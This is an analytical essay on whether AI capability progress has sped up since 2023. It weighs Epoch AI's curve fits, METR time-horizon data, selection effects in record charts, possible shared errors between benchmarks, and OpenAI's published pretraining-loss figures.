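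The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Another let the line's slope change at a date estimated from the data, and a third let the slope differ between reasoning models and the rest. The remaining five bent upward at different speeds, from slightly faster than a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

A curve with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits past data better, even when the extra bend only reflects noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the earliest AI models, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It also dropped observations to see whether a different curve would predict best.

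Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate lines described the data best overall, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the smooth upward curves predicted almost as well, so the study gives good evidence that progress since 2023 hasn't followed a single straight line, but much weaker evidence about what shape it followed.

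On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real change in slope could easily have gone undetected.

The three measures that sped up all consist mainly of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. That would limit what the result covers, but it would be a measurement error only if someone used the result to forecast AI progress in general.

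### Which models go on the chart

Choosing which models to plot can distort a trend even if every score is unbiased. Many charts show only the models that set a new record, and luck inflates record scores more when more models compete. On average, the higher scorer of two equally good models scores 0.56 standard deviations of random error above its true ability, and the highest scorer of eight scores 1.42 above. If the number of close competitors rises from two to eight over two years, and the standard deviation of the error is half a doubling, luck adds about 0.4 doublings to the measured progress in that time.

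More frequent releases can have a similar effect on charts of the best score available on each day. If companies release a new model every 12 months, the best public model is six months old on average. If they switch to every three months, its average age falls to six weeks. That drop of four and a half months means the chart may show 22.5 months' worth of progress over an 18-month period that includes the switch, even though the underlying technology is advancing at the same rate.

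Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways to deal with this:

- only the models that set a record when they came out
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record
- the best score available on each day
- the same daily series, but with a sloping line between one record and the next instead of a flat step

Using numbered releases removes much of the luck, because the researchers don't choose models by their scores. The sloping lines remove the false gain from frequent releases, because they pass through each record on its release date, regardless of how long the public waited for it. Epoch AI calculated errors both by release and by day, so that months with many releases wouldn't count for more. Its broad conclusions were the same in all four versions, so the choice of models is unlikely to have produced the acceleration.

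On the capability index, a rate calculated from only two models can depend noticeably on which two are chosen. In Epoch AI's list of record-holders, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 at the end of March 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in early March 2026, a rise of 15 points a year. Starting with o3, which came out 16 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro, gives 13 points a year. Lines fitted to all the record-holders from each starting point give much closer rates, 13.4 and 13.0 points a year. Each of the eight steps from one record to the next was smaller than 3 points, and the uncertainty interval for o3-pro was more than 5 points wide, so luck probably decided some of the records.

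A trend line through record scores also mixes companies, which can only bend it upward. Suppose one company gains 10 points a year, while another starts 10 points behind and gains 15. After two years the second company takes the lead, and the record starts rising by 15 points a year instead of 10, even though neither company has sped up.

The capability index may show a related effect. In a comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that only OpenAI accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old rate until late 2025, when that rate roughly doubled too. OpenAI led the index after its speed-up and Anthropic caught up after its later one, so the industry seems to have sped up twice, although each company did so only once. If the whole industry had doubled its speed twice, the record would now be rising at four times its original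 rate, and it isn't.

This mainly affects how we explain the later acceleration. Many people credit it to AI agents that help with AI research, which could keep speeding up progress. On nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic may instead have scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI did, which would be a one-off gain. The data for a single company are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist admits, so they don't rule out either explanation.

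METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed depends on a similar choice. It uses Anthropic's internal capability index, which includes unreleased models. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with several selections of models. Using only the largest model family of each period, dprkay found that the data fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. Outsiders can't check much further, because METR could publish very little of the underlying data.

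### Four curves that fit equally well

The LessWrong reanalysis of METR's results, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, seems to contradict Epoch AI. It fitted four curves to the same data: constant exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth, and an S-curve that levels off. All four described the results about equally well, but they give very different forecasts for the 50% horizon:

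| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law (speeding up) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (speeding up) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The data barely changed the author's starting assumption about that date, so they contained almost no information about it.

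A METR staff member replied that results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would probably be evidence against some of the curves. When the author added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, but the data now had a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed closely.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look. The reanalysis compared only smooth curves. It did not test two straight lines that meet around the release of o1, though its author would have liked to, and that description is close to the one that did best in Epoch AI's study. The reanalysis also scored its curves differently, using a standard estimate of how well each would predict individual results left out of the fit. Epoch AI predicted later models from earlier ones, which is a more direct test of a trend.

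The METR data can therefore support a past acceleration while providing little evidence about whether acceleration is continuing. For the first two years, a single change of slope in 2024 looks much like a slope that gets steeper every year. Assuming that the slope keeps getting steeper brings the forecast date for a 125-year horizon forward by about two and a half years, and a forecaster has to justify that assumption with something other than the fit.

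### Whether the measures share an error

The errors in the three measures may be related, which would weaken the evidence from all three speeding up together. Unrelated errors would rarely distort all three at the same time. But each measure joins easier tests to harder ones, and the best models moved from the easier to the harder ones at about the time reasoning models appeared. METR's shortest tasks come from a different collection than most of its longer ones. The capability index relies on old benchmarks for early models and on many new ones, often tests of reasoning, for later models.

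If the harder tests separate models more sharply, steady progress will seem to speed up when the trend switches from the easier tests to the harder ones. The harder tests probably do, because gains on each step compound over a long task. Suppose a short task has one step, a long task has ten, and a model must get every step right. When its chance of success on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its score rises by 5 points on the short task but by about 25 points on the long one, from 35% to 60%.

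The statistical models behind these measures only partly allow for this. METR fits one curve to all the tasks a model attempted, so it can't give short and long tasks different slopes. The capability index gives each benchmark its own slope but assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shape. If that assumption is wrong, part of a difference between tests can show up in the index as a difference between models.

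On this view, WeirdML showed no acceleration because it is a single benchmark with no join. Epoch AI's explanation, that developers haven't trained for this kind of work, fits the result equally well. Two of the other measures, the mathematics index and the capability index, overlap because both include the hardest level of the MATH test.

Costa's audit illustrates how few independent sources there are. Of the 71 quantitative results it examined, not counting the bare fact of a model's release, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Sixteen sources appeared in total, but by a standard measure of concentration they were equivalent to only 1.85 equally represented sources. Costa stresses that the audit was a selected sample and that the concentration isn't a criticism of METR. But too few other groups have measured the same models over several years for anyone to estimate the errors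 peculiar to METR's approach.

Repeating a measurement with the same tasks and methods reduces only the errors that vary between repetitions. If half the variance of each result comes from a shared error, the average of 52 results is about as precise as the average of two independent ones. This matters less for a trend, because critics still have to show that the shared error changed with the date. The join between easy and hard tests is a serious objection because it could cause such a change.

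One reply is that Epoch AI built the mathematics index from individual questions and estimated how sharply each one separates models, so a group of sharper questions shouldn't by itself create a bend. This is only a partial answer, because the method also pulls those estimates towards each other. A second reply is that the join would have to cause a large distortion, stretching the newest horizons by a factor of 3.8 relative to the earlier ones over 18 months.

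A single join between two collections of tasks can bend the trend only once, so a second acceleration among models that were already well into the harder tasks would need a different explanation. METR's horizons do seem to have started growing faster again in 2026, but by then METR had added much longer tasks, which created another join. The most useful check would be to fit the trend to one collection of tasks at a time, using models from both sides of the supposed acceleration.

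### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A measure with no tasks, graders or harness would avoid many of these problems. In November 2026 OpenAI published one. Language models first learn by predicting text, a stage called pretraining, and later stages such as reinforcement learning teach them to solve problems and use tools. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives "chocolate" some probability of coming next. Averaging over every token in a test text gives

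loss = −average of ln(probability given to the actual next token)

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss, also called log-perplexity, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, where lower is better. The geometric mean probability these models gave the correct token was 37% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%, began to produce major results in mathematics.

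*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed this as a measure for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected lines to the figures for OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

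Most of the errors that affect benchmarks don't affect loss. Measuring loss doesn't require anyone to time people, write a prompt, limit attempts or decide whether an answer is acceptable. A model can't improve its loss by finding a hidden solution, and OpenAI says that letting the model reason first doesn't lower its loss. The test text is code that OpenAI keeps out of training, which should prevent direct leaks.

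The text used to measure loss also seems to have stayed the same. Cotra and Denain describe it as a fixed dataset from OpenAI's own codebase. OpenAI has tracked loss since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), but has used internal code only for models from GPT-3.5 on. The published series starts with GPT-3.5, so it doesn't include a switch from one kind of text to another.

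How OpenAI splits that text into tokens is less certain. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. Because loss is an average per token, splitting the same code into 5% fewer tokens raises the loss by about 5%, even if the model predicts the code equally well.

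A change like that in May 2024 would have hidden some of the early progress. By the step formula, 5% fewer tokens would make the measured early decline about 0.02 a year too slow. The true early rate would then be about 0.043 a year, and the acceleration would be less than fourfold instead of sevenfold. But a tokenizer change couldn't explain the fast decline in 2026. At 0.156 a year, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November. To cause that drop by itself, a new tokenizer would have to split the same code into about 15% more tokens. New tokenizers have tended to have larger vocabularies, which split the same code into fewer tokens.

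The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out data. Every model is tested on the same held-out code, so an unusually easy sample would mostly shift the level. But a small sample makes the result more sensitive to any near-duplicates of that code in newer models' training data.

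Changes in the training data are a more general problem. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on the public datasets and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on one fixed text would favor models trained on similar material. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in computing efficiency over the period and better methods for a 3.7-fold gain.

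OpenAI's data have surely changed as well. If its newer models train on a larger share of code, or on code more like OpenAI's own, their loss on OpenAI's code will fall faster than their loss on other text. Measuring loss on several kinds of text would show whether this happened. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* reports similar results for code, web pages and mixed text. This is mildly reassuring, although that study asked a different question.

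Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to The Rupture Brief. OpenAI trained o1 to reason with reinforcement learning after pretraining. Ivanov estimates that, among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss still rises at 52% of the overall rate of improvement of the best open-weight models (interval 35% to 75%).

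For the same reason, OpenAI's loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while benchmark scores rose greatly. The loss data therefore don't confirm the acceleration of 2024, but concern a separate one in 2026.

That acceleration may be real and still be a poor guide to the future. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then released the accumulated improvements almost at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the base model of March 2026 as the product of two years of research. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but thinks METR should have ruled it out before considering others. If this explanation is right, the same delay caused both the slow decline in loss before 2026 and the fast one since. Over the whole four years, the loss fell by an average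 of about 0.05 a year. The 2026 rate is about three times that average, whereas it is seven times the earlier rate.

Figures from a second company could help. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's figures but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Each company uses its own code, so the levels and slopes can't be compared directly, but the dates of any bends can. If both curves steepened in the same months, a delay peculiar to OpenAI or a fault in its test text would be a less likely explanation.

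Using loss to set limits could also make it a less accurate measure of progress. Kaplan argues that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Capability would then keep rising while the loss stayed just above the limit, so the loss trend would increasingly understate progress.

The capability index gives a rough idea of how much the faster decline in loss has mattered so far. The highest score rose from 158.6 in early March 2026 to 174 in November, a rate of about 23 points a year, compared with 13 over the previous year. The two scores come from different versions of the index, which have differed by 3 points for one model. Allowing for a difference of that size lowers the recent rate to about 18 points a year. So while OpenAI's loss was falling seven times as fast as before, the best index scores were rising perhaps 1.4 to 1.7 times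 as fast as before.
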